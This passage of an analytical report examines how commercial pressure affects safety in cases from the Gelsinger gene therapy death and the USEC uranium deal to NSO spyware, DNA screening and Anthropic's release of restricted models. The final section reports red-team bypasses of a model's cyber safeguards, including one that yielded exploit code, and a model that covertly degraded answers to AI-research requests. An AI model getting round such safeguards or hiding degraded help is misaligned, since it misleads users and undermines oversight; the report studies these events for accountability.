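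Both sets of findings could also be right. A scientist can publish more papers while delaying some and refusing to share the materials behind others, as when Google DeepMind first published its protein model AlphaFold 3 without the code. The amount of commercial work may matter too. In the 1994–95 survey, scientists with industry funding published 14.6 articles in three years, compared with 10.1 for those without it. But scientists who got more than two-thirds of their research support from industry published less than those who got a smaller share, and their articles were less influential than those of scientists with no industry funding.

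### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

The best-known evidence on commercial ties and physical danger comes from a clinical trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a mild form of a genetic disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs generally controlled it. In 1999 he volunteered to test a virus that researchers had altered to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into the liver. The trial was meant only to find a safe dose, so volunteers could not expect to benefit. On 13 September, Gelsinger became the second person to receive the highest dose. He had a massive immune reaction to the virus and died four days later.

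*The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008) reports that James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and was the official sponsor of the Gelsinger trial, had helped found Genovo in 1992. The company held the rights to market his gene therapy discoveries, and by 1999 it was providing a substantial part of the institute's budget, more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo, and Penn owned 3.2%. The head of Penn's technology transfer centre had told a newspaper the year before that the university was "looking for some home runs".

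Penn had considered the conflict of interest years earlier. In 1995 a university committee asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research that affected Genovo. The draft minutes of one meeting also included a question about how he and Penn could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes left it out. The committee let him keep his shares without voting rights and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. These measures limited his control over Genovo, but he still stood to gain if the research succeeded.

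After Jesse's death, investigators and reporters found serious failures in the trial:

- His liver function on the day of the infusion was too poor for him to qualify.
- Earlier volunteers had liver reactions severe enough that the trial's own rules required a pause. The researchers neither paused nor immediately told the FDA.
- Monkeys had died after doses about 15 times as high as Jesse's, relative to body weight. The researchers were slow to tell the FDA about these animal tests.
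- The researchers had agreed to exclude more people at risk of liver damage but did not do so.
- An earlier version of the consent form mentioned the monkey deaths, but the version Jesse received did not.

The consent form disclosed that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Such a disclosure was highly unusual at the time, but it gave no amounts. Jesse's father, Paul, writes in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that volunteers had suffered toxic reactions at a tenth of Jesse's dose.

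The FDA shut down all the institute's trials in January 2000. That November it accused Wilson of six violations, including giving Penn's ethics board inaccurate safety reports and failing to obtain proper consent. He contested many of the allegations. Penn settled the family's lawsuit the same month for an undisclosed sum.

The federal government also brought civil claims, which it settled in 2005. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) reproduces the official announcement. The government alleged that the trial should have stopped because of earlier toxic reactions, and that reports to regulators misrepresented what had happened to volunteers. Penn paid $517,496 and its partner, Children's National Medical Center, paid $514,622. Wilson agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and two colleagues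 accepted three years of supervision. None of them admitted the allegations.

In August 2000, another company agreed to buy Genovo. Wilson was to receive shares then worth about $13.5 million, and Penn shares worth about $1.4 million. The shares later fell sharply in value. Penn's payment to the government was a little over a third of what its Genovo stake was worth at the sale.

### Whether money caused the failures

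Wilson denied that the prospect of financial gain had influenced any clinical decision, and Steinbrook finds no evidence that it contributed to the death. Paul Gelsinger at first defended the researchers, but he changed his mind at a public meeting in December 1999, when he learned that the treatment had never worked in humans. Ten years after his son's death, he was still asking Penn and the FDA to release their records (*Seeking justice for my son*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009).

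Most of the known failures helped the trial continue, as one would expect if money had influenced the researchers. But they might have made the same mistakes because they wanted to be first, or to help babies dying of the severe form of the disease. Penn's argument that Wilson did not recruit or treat patients is a weak defence, because he helped design the trial, and the FDA said he was present when the team discussed prospective volunteers and changes to the protocol.

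Researchers outside Wilson's institute also commonly failed to report harm. After Jesse's death, the NIH and the FDA reminded gene therapy researchers of their duty to report serious problems, and the NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some of them about earlier deaths. This does not rule out a role for money, since the other researchers may have had commercial ties as well.

In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010), the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson examined internal Penn documents from the Gelsinger family's lawsuit. The documents implied that James Wilson's stake was worth $28.5 million to $33 million when Penn approved it. Even so, she concludes that stricter limits on such stakes would not have made a difference in Gelsinger's case. She recommends continuing checks on any trial that involves a large financial interest.

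Penn's ethics board had approved a consent form that mentioned the monkey deaths. It had told the researchers not to change the form without permission, but trusted them to comply. Regular monitoring could have caught the change, whatever the reason for it. Fretwell Wilson doubts that anyone could prove what role money played unless a researcher confessed.

Her recommendation fits the Gujarat pollution experiment, where unannounced rechecks were part of a system that made auditors more honest. It would also suit AI developers, because an outsider can check whether a company ran the safety tests it promised and reported the results without having to decide whether greed, haste or ambition caused a missing test.

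To measure how much commercial stakes increase danger, researchers would need to compare safety failures in many similar trials, some with investigators who owned shares in the sponsor and some without.

### University rules on conflicts of interest

Before the case, American rules relied mainly on disclosure to the university. From 1995, scientists with federal health funding had to report financial interests above $10,000 a year, or more than 5% of a company, if these might affect their research. The university then decided what to do and told the government only that it had managed or removed a conflict. From 1998, the FDA also required disclosure of payments above $25,000 from a trial's sponsor, but only when the company applied for approval of the drug, after the volunteers had taken the risk.

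Universities' conflict-of-interest rules were often loose. Issues in Science and Technology describes a review of these policies at 100 leading research universities. Fewer than 20% of the policies set limits on financial ties with industry, and only 12% limited how long a scientist could delay publication.

An outside panel that reviewed Penn's institute in 2000 advised against letting investigators or the university own shares in companies whose treatments they tested, even if the shares had no practical effect. In 2003, Penn adopted a strict policy that generally barred researchers who ran clinical trials from owning any part of a privately held sponsor. For a publicly traded sponsor, the limit was $10,000 or 5% of the company. These restrictions applied during the trial and for a year afterwards, but a committee could grant exceptions in "compelling circumstances". Penn also increased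 the staff of the office that supports its ethics boards from five to 23.

National changes were weaker. The FDA and the NIH increased inspections of gene therapy trials and opened a public database of the trials in 2004. The government also issued guidance on financial conflicts that year, but it had no legal force. As of 2007, Congress had passed no law to better protect research volunteers. Limits on secrecy have spread more widely, and most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay publication only briefly, usually for less than six months.

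People still disagree about whether to ban these conflicts of interest or manage them. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, argued for eliminating as many as possible, because patients should not have to wonder about a doctor's motives. An article in Issues in Science and Technology calls trying to eliminate all of them misguided, since commercial ties also bring money, materials and useful products. It recommends fuller disclosure and review by a committee that includes people from outside the university.

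The Penn panel treated medicine as a special case, contrasting new therapies with investments in "computer technology", which it said involved no responsibility for patient care. That distinction was reasonable in 2000, but it would not excuse the developer of an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, made far more from drug development than most universities do. In 1998 it began supporting the search for drugs to repair the faulty protein behind the disease. Preston Campbell (2018), giving the foundation's own account in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress*, says that it paid for companies' early research to reduce their risk, shared scientific tools with them, and used its network of clinics to help run trials.

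One of the results was ivacaftor, a drug from Vertex that helps patients with certain gene variants. The foundation put $75 million into its development and received royalty rights. According to *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model*, the foundation sold its rights to future royalties in 2014 for $3.3 billion, 44 times its investment.

Ivacaftor cost about $300,000 per patient per year, and patients need it for life. *Ivacaftor Therapy in CF Patients* calls such prices exorbitant and reports that insurers often required case-by-case approval. About 1,200 Americans qualified for the drug under its early approval.

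The paper on open science contrasts the foundation's approach with that of two other medical charities, the Medicines for Malaria Venture and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which have negotiated licences that require affordable prices. The paper describes M4K Pharma, a company that plans to use such licences and so has an interest in the comparison. The foundation could reply that strict price conditions might have driven away the companies it needed, since it was offering to share the cost of a risky search for a drug with few potential buyers.

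After the sale, the foundation's income no longer depended on the drug's price. At an assumed royalty rate of 10%, 1,200 patients paying $300,000 a year each would have generated $360 million in annual sales and $36 million for the foundation. If Vertex had halved the price and the number of patients had stayed the same, the foundation would have lost $18 million a year before the sale, but nothing after it. The foundation could therefore call for lower prices or support a rival drug without reducing its own income.

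Selling royalties for a lump sum still leaves the seller with a conflict of interest before the sale, because buyers pay more for royalties on an expensive drug. At $300,000 a patient each year, $3.3 billion equals about nine years of sales to those 1,200 Americans, so the buyer must have expected many more patients, or royalties on other drugs too. If the foundation had insisted on a low price when it first funded the research, it would probably have received much less, and by 2014 adding that condition would have been expensive.

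The concern in the foundation's case is that a high price keeps a useful drug from people who need it. A developer that relaxes its safeguards for money creates a different problem, because it gives people access to something that may be dangerous. The case is therefore poor evidence of how much risk a project will accept, though it does illustrate how a project can stop depending on sales.

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation could give up its financial interest in ivacaftor's sales because Vertex made and sold the drug. An AI developer would find this hard to copy. It can raise a lump sum by selling shares, but it still has to run the product, and its new shareholders expect a return from future sales.

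## Laboratories that sell products of dangerous technology

A few laboratories and companies have sold products of technology that, unlike the drug the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation profited from, posed a danger to outsiders. These products include a deadly toxin, uranium from nuclear warheads and software for breaking into phones.

### Medicines from Porton Down

Porton Down, in southern England, is best known for Britain's military research on chemical and biological weapons. In 1979 the government moved some of the site's microbiology into the civilian Public Health Laboratory Service, as the Centre for Applied Microbiology and Research. The centre worked with dangerous microbes and toxins and also made medicines for sale. One was Dysport, a treatment for cerebral palsy that contains a tiny amount of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Another was Erwinase, an enzyme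 that treats childhood leukaemia.

Porton Products, a private company, marketed the centre's products worldwide from April 1985 to October 1998, according to *Porton Products Ltd*, a ministerial answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The French company Beaufour Ipsen bought Porton Products in 1994. A patient who receives a finished medicine gets almost none of the dangerous technology used to make it. An AI developer that ran its model in-house and sold only the results would similarly keep most of the dangerous technology from its customers.

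Commercial work was an important source of funding for the centre, but it did not cover most of its costs. Hansard (1991) reports that work for Porton International, the group that included Porton Products, accounted for about 20% of the centre's costs. The public health service covered about 40%, and other government departments and grants covered the rest. The centre later became part of the Health Protection Agency, whose *Annual Report and Accounts 2010/11* reports that the agency raised £146 million that year, or 45% of its gross operating costs. That figure covers the whole agency and includes research grants, so it is a poor measure of how far Porton Down depended on medicines.

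The parliamentary answers give no sign that the centre loosened its control of toxins or microbes to please a buyer. This is weak evidence, because the MPs were asking about money and customers rather than safety. The government also paid for some of the dangerous work directly, which would have reduced any temptation to relax safety for customers. Hansard (2003) records £2.4 million for running costs and £8 million for capital spending in 2002–03 on the site's capacity to respond to attacks, including biodefence research.

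Commercial ties made the centre's affairs harder to follow. Porton International (1987) told its shareholders that its relationship with the public laboratory was developing through "increasingly effective programmes". When an MP asked in 1990 what the relationship earned, the minister replied that he could give the group's total payments but could not separate out the income from the marketing agreement (Hansard, 1990). A later minister suggested that an MP who wanted to know the customers' identities should ask Beaufour Ipsen, a French company over which Parliament had less power than it had over a public laboratory.

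By 2002, Beaufour Ipsen was also marketing Dysport for non-medical use. Hansard's *Cosmetic Treatment* (2002) records that any income the centre earned went towards its running costs. Weisbrod's worry about non-profits applies here because a public health laboratory was earning money from a product with little connection to public health. But cosmetic sales alone do not make the toxin easier to steal or misuse.

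In 2015 the government moved the medicines into a separate company, Porton Biopharma, with more than 200 staff. According to Drug Target Review's *PHE spins out its drug development and production as a new company*, the health secretary owned all of it, and its dividends were to support Public Health England, the agency that had run the site. The company also took over production of Britain's licensed anthrax vaccine. Public Health England's *Biopharmaceutical manufacturing and product development* describes the agency as the vaccine's sole manufacturer, supplying the health and defence ministries.

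Ten years later, Porton Biopharma was preparing to stop manufacturing after difficulties in its market (Markson, 2025, *DHSC-owned drug development company to cease manufacturing*). It was still the only maker of the licensed anthrax vaccine. The sales had therefore created a different problem from lax security, because a company that depends on sales can fail, and the country may lose part of its defences if it does.

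### The company that bought Russia's warhead uranium

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium before delivery, and power stations would use it as fuel. Each delivery removed material that someone could have stolen and made into a bomb. A company that bought less uranium would leave more danger in the world, whereas an AI developer usually reduces danger by selling less.

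The government gave the job to one agent, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). Congress had created USEC in 1992 as a state-owned company to sell fuel from the country's two uranium enrichment plants. In July 1998 the government sold USEC to private shareholders for about $1.9 billion, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

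Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, had already explained why USEC was a poor choice:

- USEC could make a unit of enrichment for about $60, but had to pay Russia $82.
- The Russian ministry that received the money was one of USEC's few competitors.
- USEC's own plants already had too little work, and Russian fuel would leave them with less.

Ten tonnes of warhead uranium contained about 1.8 million units of enrichment. By Falkenrath's figures, buying that much would have cost USEC roughly $40 million in lost profit. He blamed the officials who had given the company the job without studying its interests and began to supervise it closely only in late 1995. He did not blame the company for acting on those interests, since its managers had a duty to present and future shareholders.

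In July 1996 Russia offered to dilute 18 tonnes of highly enriched uranium the following year. Neff writes in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that USEC refused to take the fuel from more than 12 tonnes because it would make its own plants less profitable. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1996, gave a harsher account in the House Committee on Commerce's hearing *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). He said that USEC turned down a Russian offer of substantially more uranium and paid what he could only interpret as "hush money" to keep the agreement secret. According to Stiglitz, USEC's representatives then assured officials that they would never slow the flow of uranium, unaware that some people in the room knew about the agreement.

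Stiglitz had campaigned against selling USEC, and Neff had proposed the uranium deal, so neither was neutral. But they agree that USEC refused the extra uranium. USEC was still state-owned at the time, so private shareholders cannot have caused the refusal. The coming sale may have caused it, because higher profits would have made the company more attractive to investors.

| Year | Warhead uranium due under the amended contract (tonnes) | Diluted (tonnes) |
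|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 |

By the end of 1999, Russia had diluted about 20% less uranium than the contract called for. USEC's reluctance explains at most part of this shortfall. GAO attributes about a fifth of it to early equipment trouble in Russia and the rest to interrupted deliveries. Russia stopped deliveries three times because it could not sell the natural uranium it received as part of its payment. American and European trade restrictions limited where it could sell, and the price was falling. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* explains that Russia regarded this natural uranium as a state asset, like gold. Congress eventually provided $325 million to buy two years' worth of it.

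USEC may have made the price problem worse. The Department of Energy had given it about 73 million pounds of natural uranium, and USEC's revenue from selling natural uranium roughly quadrupled between 1997 and 2000. One mining industry official blamed these sales for pushing prices below most producers' costs, while another blamed cheap supplies from elsewhere. In Columbia University's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026), the former uranium executive also treats the trade restrictions as a major obstacle.

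### How USEC behaved in private hands

In 1999 USEC, by then privately owned, considered resigning as agent for the deal unless the government paid it $200 million. It was still making money on Russian fuel, but less than it had expected when its shares went on sale. The Secretary of Energy replied that the company's true need might be "much lower, or zero". The government refused to pay and began interviewing possible replacements. USEC stayed, explaining that leaving would cost it more in the long run.

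The government's position was weaker than this outcome suggests. The Department of Energy depended on USEC's own cost figures to judge the request. A 1998 presidential order required a committee of officials to prepare procedures for replacing USEC, but the committee had not done so when the company threatened to resign, and it could not show GAO any minutes of its meetings. The department argued that it would have had over a year to find a replacement, because USEC had to keep buying for a time after resigning. GAO still recommended a written plan. According to a later update in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the government never adopted one, though a 2002 agreement reserved its right to remove USEC.

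USEC's promises about its plants had a similar weakness. Before the sale, its chief executive, William Timbers, wrote that every plan it was considering required both plants to run until 2004. A contract with the Treasury made this binding, but let USEC close a plant if its credit rating fell below investment grade. In February 2000, USEC announced that it would buy back 20 million shares, and a rating agency downgraded it the next day. That June, it said it would stop enriching uranium at one plant in 2001. The workers' union told the House Committee on Commerce that USEC had arranged its own release from the commitment. The union had jobs to protect, and USEC's earnings were already falling, but the company had considerable control over the condition that released it. An AI developer's safety commitment would have the same flaw if the developer could trigger the exception itself.

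The union also obtained transcripts of USEC's board meetings through a lawsuit. Before the sale, two groups of companies bidding for USEC had told the board they would delay or limit investment in a new laser process for enriching uranium. Timbers wanted to sell shares to the public instead, and the process was central to his plan. The chairman asked Timbers for his view rather than seeking an independent opinion. Timbers described himself as "very biased" towards his own plan, and the board chose it. USEC abandoned the laser process in June 1999, less than a year after the sale. The union says the share prospectus did not mention the bidders' doubts.

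According to the union, Timbers earned $325,000 a year under public ownership. In early 1999 he received a $600,000 salary, a bonus of about $618,000 and shares worth $900,000 when the union reported them. He may have believed in the laser process as sincerely as the advisers in Moore and colleagues' bargaining experiment believed in their valuations.

Neff warned in 2001 that Russia might abandon the deal because USEC was offering too low a price. USEC also wanted to buy newly made Russian fuel that had never been in a warhead, which would earn money without removing any danger. According to the Arms Control Association, members of a House committee complained that this "dilutes" the purpose of the deal.

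The deal nevertheless reached its goal. The last shipment left for USEC's plant in Kentucky in December 2013, and USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013) puts the total at 500 tonnes, equivalent to 20,000 warheads. World Nuclear News' *Final line under US-Russia HEU deal* confirms that USEC remained the American agent throughout. USEC filed for bankruptcy protection three months after the last shipment, following three years of losses, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *USEC Timeline*.

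USEC's commercial dependence on Russian fuel probably helped the deal survive. In 1996 the company could protect its profits by buying less from Russia. By 2000, Russian fuel made up over half of its sales and it was about to close one of its two plants, so it needed that fuel to serve its customers. It still had a reason to bargain for a low price, which could have driven Russia away, but it no longer had much reason to stop buying.

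### NSO Group

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, software that lets a government agency secretly read what is on someone's phone. Unlike Porton Down's customers, NSO's customers use the dangerous technology itself. NSO has no public laboratory budget, so it depends entirely on sales and investors.

NSO Group's *Human Rights Policy* describes contracts that allow customers to use its products only to prevent and investigate serious crime, including terrorism. The company examines prospective customers' human rights records and can end a contract if it confirms misuse. According to its *NSO Transparency Report*, it also needs export approval from Israel, Bulgaria or Cyprus, depending on where it ships from. This is a form of trusted access in which both the seller and a government decide who can buy.

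NSO has reported rejecting more than $300 million in sales opportunities over human rights concerns. It also reported suspending or cutting off six government customers in 2022 and 2023, which lost it $57 million in revenue, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, a news story from January 2026. For 2024, it reported opening three investigations, cutting off one customer, requiring changes from another and turning down over $20 million in new business.

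If these figures are right, NSO's rules cost it significant revenue. But the company did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check whether it cut off the worst ones. Counting rejected opportunities also tends to overstate the loss, since some of those sales might never have gone through. Three investigations in a year could mean that misuse is rare or that NSO seldom looks for it.

Outside evidence suggests the restrictions often failed. The Record reports that Amnesty International found Pegasus used against members of civil society in the same country three times in two years. It also says that NSO's technology has been tied to the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a link the company denies. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, said NSO had "no problem selling to autocrats" whatever its stated policy.

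Export controls did not stop sales to authoritarian governments. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, pointed out that Israel had approved such sales, including to Saudi Arabia. A government that licenses exports may itself want a sale, perhaps to help a domestic industry or win favour abroad. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that European Union countries continued to export surveillance technology to places where it had probably contributed to abuses, and that official guidelines had severely weakened the reporting requirements.

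Rules that were too weak from the start would explain these reports about NSO at least as well as rules that loosened over time. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know which customers NSO accepted and refused each year, and why.

Disclosure did increase. NSO published its first transparency report in 2021, according to a later report its representatives filed with the US government (NSO Group (2024)). But the reports also promote the company. The 2024 filing opens with the argument that recent events in Israel had again shown the need for technology like NSO's. Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* compares an NSO report to a sales brochure and criticizes it for ignoring compensation for victims and omitting some of the lawsuits against the company.

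The strongest pressure on NSO came from the United States, where it wanted to sell its products. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist, which restricts what American companies can supply to it. NSO has since lobbied heavily in Washington. According to *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), NSO announced in November 2025 that David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and once Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, would become its chairman. So a company can also use its product revenue to try to change government restrictions.

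### Keeping research and sales apart

Some governments have tried to prevent these conflicts of interest by limiting what a laboratory may sell. The United States pays universities, non-profits and companies to run federally funded research and development centres, including the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. These centres have access to government secrets and rivals' confidential information. In return, federal purchasing rules require them to be objective and free of organisational conflicts of interest. They may not compete with outside companies for federal contracts, except contracts to run such a centre.

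The rule fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on forbidding side activities, but it still allows considerable commerce. The organisation that runs a centre can compete through its other divisions, and the centres can license inventions to companies. The laser process that USEC abandoned came largely from Livermore, and the Department of Energy had spent more than $1.7 billion on it. Livermore's budget did not depend on selling the fuel, but the people who later judged the process for USEC's board stood to gain a great deal from it.

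In 2001 Britain's Ministry of Defence split its research agency, which had both advised the government and done work for industry. About a quarter of the staff went to the state-owned Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which kept the most sensitive work, including chemical and biological defence at Porton Down. According to Hansard, only Dstl's Porton Down site tested for the poison ricin. The rest of the agency became QinetiQ, a company that could sell more freely. The American investment firm Carlyle bought a stake in 2003, and QinetiQ's shares began trading in London in 2006.

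The split gave the government scientific advisers who had no financial stake in the products they assessed. QinetiQ still depended on the government, its largest customer. There is no similar agency that stayed whole to compare with, so nobody can measure whether the split made dangerous work safer.

An AI developer often cannot separate the sensitive technology from the product in this way, but it could move the staff who judge a model's danger into a separate organisation with its own funding. Without guaranteed access to the model and the test results, that organisation might have to rely on the developer's figures, as the Department of Energy had to rely on USEC's.

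### DNA companies that screen their orders

Companies that make DNA to order sell a dual-use product. Researchers use it to develop medicines, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. Many companies therefore check who is buying and whether the order contains dangerous sequences. They spend money on these checks and turn away some customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who never buy from them.

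The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids, and the industry adopted its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the government required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers had to comply from 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the rules. According to ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an update will follow once a new framework is available.

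In early 2026 screening was still largely voluntary. No country had a law that required DNA companies to do it, according to The Counterfactual, and California's requirement covered only its state university system. Several governments were considering more:

- In the United States, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill on 29 January 2026 that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of both orders and customers (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)).
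- The European Commission had included screening in a biotechnology bill, and Britain had said it would consider a mandate, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).
- A California bill would impose similar requirements within the state.

AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that many in the industry support mandatory screening and already screen voluntarily. AEI bases the claim on interviews with companies and with scientists who had spoken in favour of legislation, so it may overstate the support. But the position makes commercial sense, because a company that screens has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a law would remove the rival's advantage. Large companies might also welcome rules that burden small competitors, although several free screening tools make that less of a concern.

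These companies are good evidence that commercial sellers will accept some cost for safety without a law requiring it. However, a customer whom one company refuses can try a less careful one. Screening also needs to improve, because a company that leaves its screening unchanged could let through more danger each year. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article, warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on a list, or divide it into orders that each look harmless.

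### Why the outcomes differ

Commercial income seems to have had little effect on Porton Down's restrictions, while NSO's customers apparently misused its product repeatedly. The most obvious explanation is that NSO's product was easier to misuse. A vial of Dysport is of little use as a weapon, but a government agency can use Pegasus against a journalist as easily as against a terrorist. In this respect, an AI company that sells access to a powerful model is closer to NSO than to Porton Down, even if it keeps the model on its own computers and can cut customers off.

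The Porton centre also depended less on sales than NSO did. Commercial work came to about a fifth of the centre's costs in 1991, while NSO would have had no business without sales. Porton Down was state-owned and sold mainly to health services rather than to police and spies. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effects of the product, the funding, the owner and the customers.

USEC's history suggests that public ownership and low dependence are not enough to make a seller choose the safer option. USEC turned down Russian uranium while the company was still state-owned, and later completed the deal as a struggling private company that relied on Russian fuel. Whether the safer choice also earned it money seems to have mattered more. The government's willingness to look for another agent also helped, since USEC dropped its demand for $200 million once officials started interviewing replacements.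 NSO's critics, by contrast, could publicise abuses of Pegasus but could not transfer the company's contracts to a more careful seller.

The surviving records probably make commercial pressure look more harmful than it usually is. USEC's troubles led to hearings, audits and a lawsuit, all of which produced documents. Its eventual success attracted much less attention, and Newton says he has always been surprised by how few people know about it. A laboratory that quietly refuses a risky sale may leave no public record.

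Secrecy can also hide failures. USEC's board transcripts came out only because a union sued, and NSO still does not name its customers. Parts of Porton Down's work are classified, so Parliament might never have learned of a breach there.

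## How Anthropic turned a restricted model into a public product

In April 2026, Anthropic would not sell its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. By November, anyone could buy a successor, with filters, for less than half the price. In between, Anthropic repeatedly changed the filters, the list of approved users and its rules on customer data. It published a good deal about these changes, so outsiders can check some of them for signs that its safeguards weakened.

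### From vetted partners to general sale

Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, so Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of network defenders and companies that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models this capable to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and in June it judged that they could.

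On 1 June, the company confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale. Eight days later, it released a newer model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5, which had more safeguards, went on general sale. Both cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). That was double the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It was also less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview must have cost more than $20 for input and $100 for output.

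Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When they flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered it instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most requests about biology or chemistry triggered the switch, so a biologist would have seen it far more often than an accountant.

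Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published with the model, gives some evidence that the cyber safeguards worked. They intervened in 407 of 410 runs of one hacking test, although those runs were repeated attempts at only 41 problems. In another test, an automated attacker tried to trick models into completing short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which was already on sale.

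Britain's AI Security Institute had less reassuring results. Within a few hours, its testers found a way to make the model answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole attack. The institute was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale.

Anthropic's rules for cyber risk have two tiers, and it placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, for models that still need human help to carry out large attacks. It therefore did not have to change a risk threshold to release the model. Anthropic also added further cyber safeguards voluntarily, so it could relax them later without changing its thresholds.

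The biological threshold was harder to judge. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the higher of two levels applies to a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach that level, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but Anthropic considered the result the strongest single sign that the model might be near the threshold.

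The experiments with professional auditors suggest that honest people can lean towards their employer's interest in judgements like this, and Anthropic had filed for its share sale the week before. But the company responded to its doubts by blocking most biology requests, which made the product nearly useless to drug companies that might have paid for it.

### The limit on AI research

Fable 5 also had a hidden limit on requests about building frontier AI models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article published that week, reported that the model degraded its answers to such requests, while flagged biology questions went openly to Opus. Anthropic apologised, and by 11 June it had changed the limit to send these requests to an Opus model too.

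The change kept the safeguard but made Anthropic more honest with users about it. Anthropic justified the limit by saying that faster progress by other developers could produce dangerous systems without adequate protection. But the limit also made Fable less useful to Anthropic's competitors, and the system card lists it in a section heading as one of the "competitive use safeguards". Commercial interests can therefore strengthen the case for a restriction as well as weaken it, so outsiders should not assume that every tight restriction exists only for safety.

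### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order barred access for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable blocked as a precaution.

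Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

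The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests. If Anthropic was right that the reported bypass posed little danger, the change did little for safety and made the product worse. It may still have been worth making, since the same technique might have worked on something more serious. The episode also shows how much power an outside authority can have, because the government stopped sales within three days of launch even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had strong commercial reasons to keep the model available.

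In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers were meant to block. Prohibited uses included ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. A second group, "high-risk dual use", covered work that security professionals do but that criminals could copy, such as writing exploits or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. Fable 5 was meant to block all of this group too, until Anthropic had better ways to ensure that only trustworthy users had access.

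That last item depends on what widely available models can do. When Anthropic or a rival releases a better model, some vulnerabilities stop being hard for such models to find, and Fable could then help with them without any change to the written rule. This may be reasonable, because withholding help that attackers can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if every developer uses the same rule, each release can justify the next, and they can all come to accept more danger.

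### The biology filter in August

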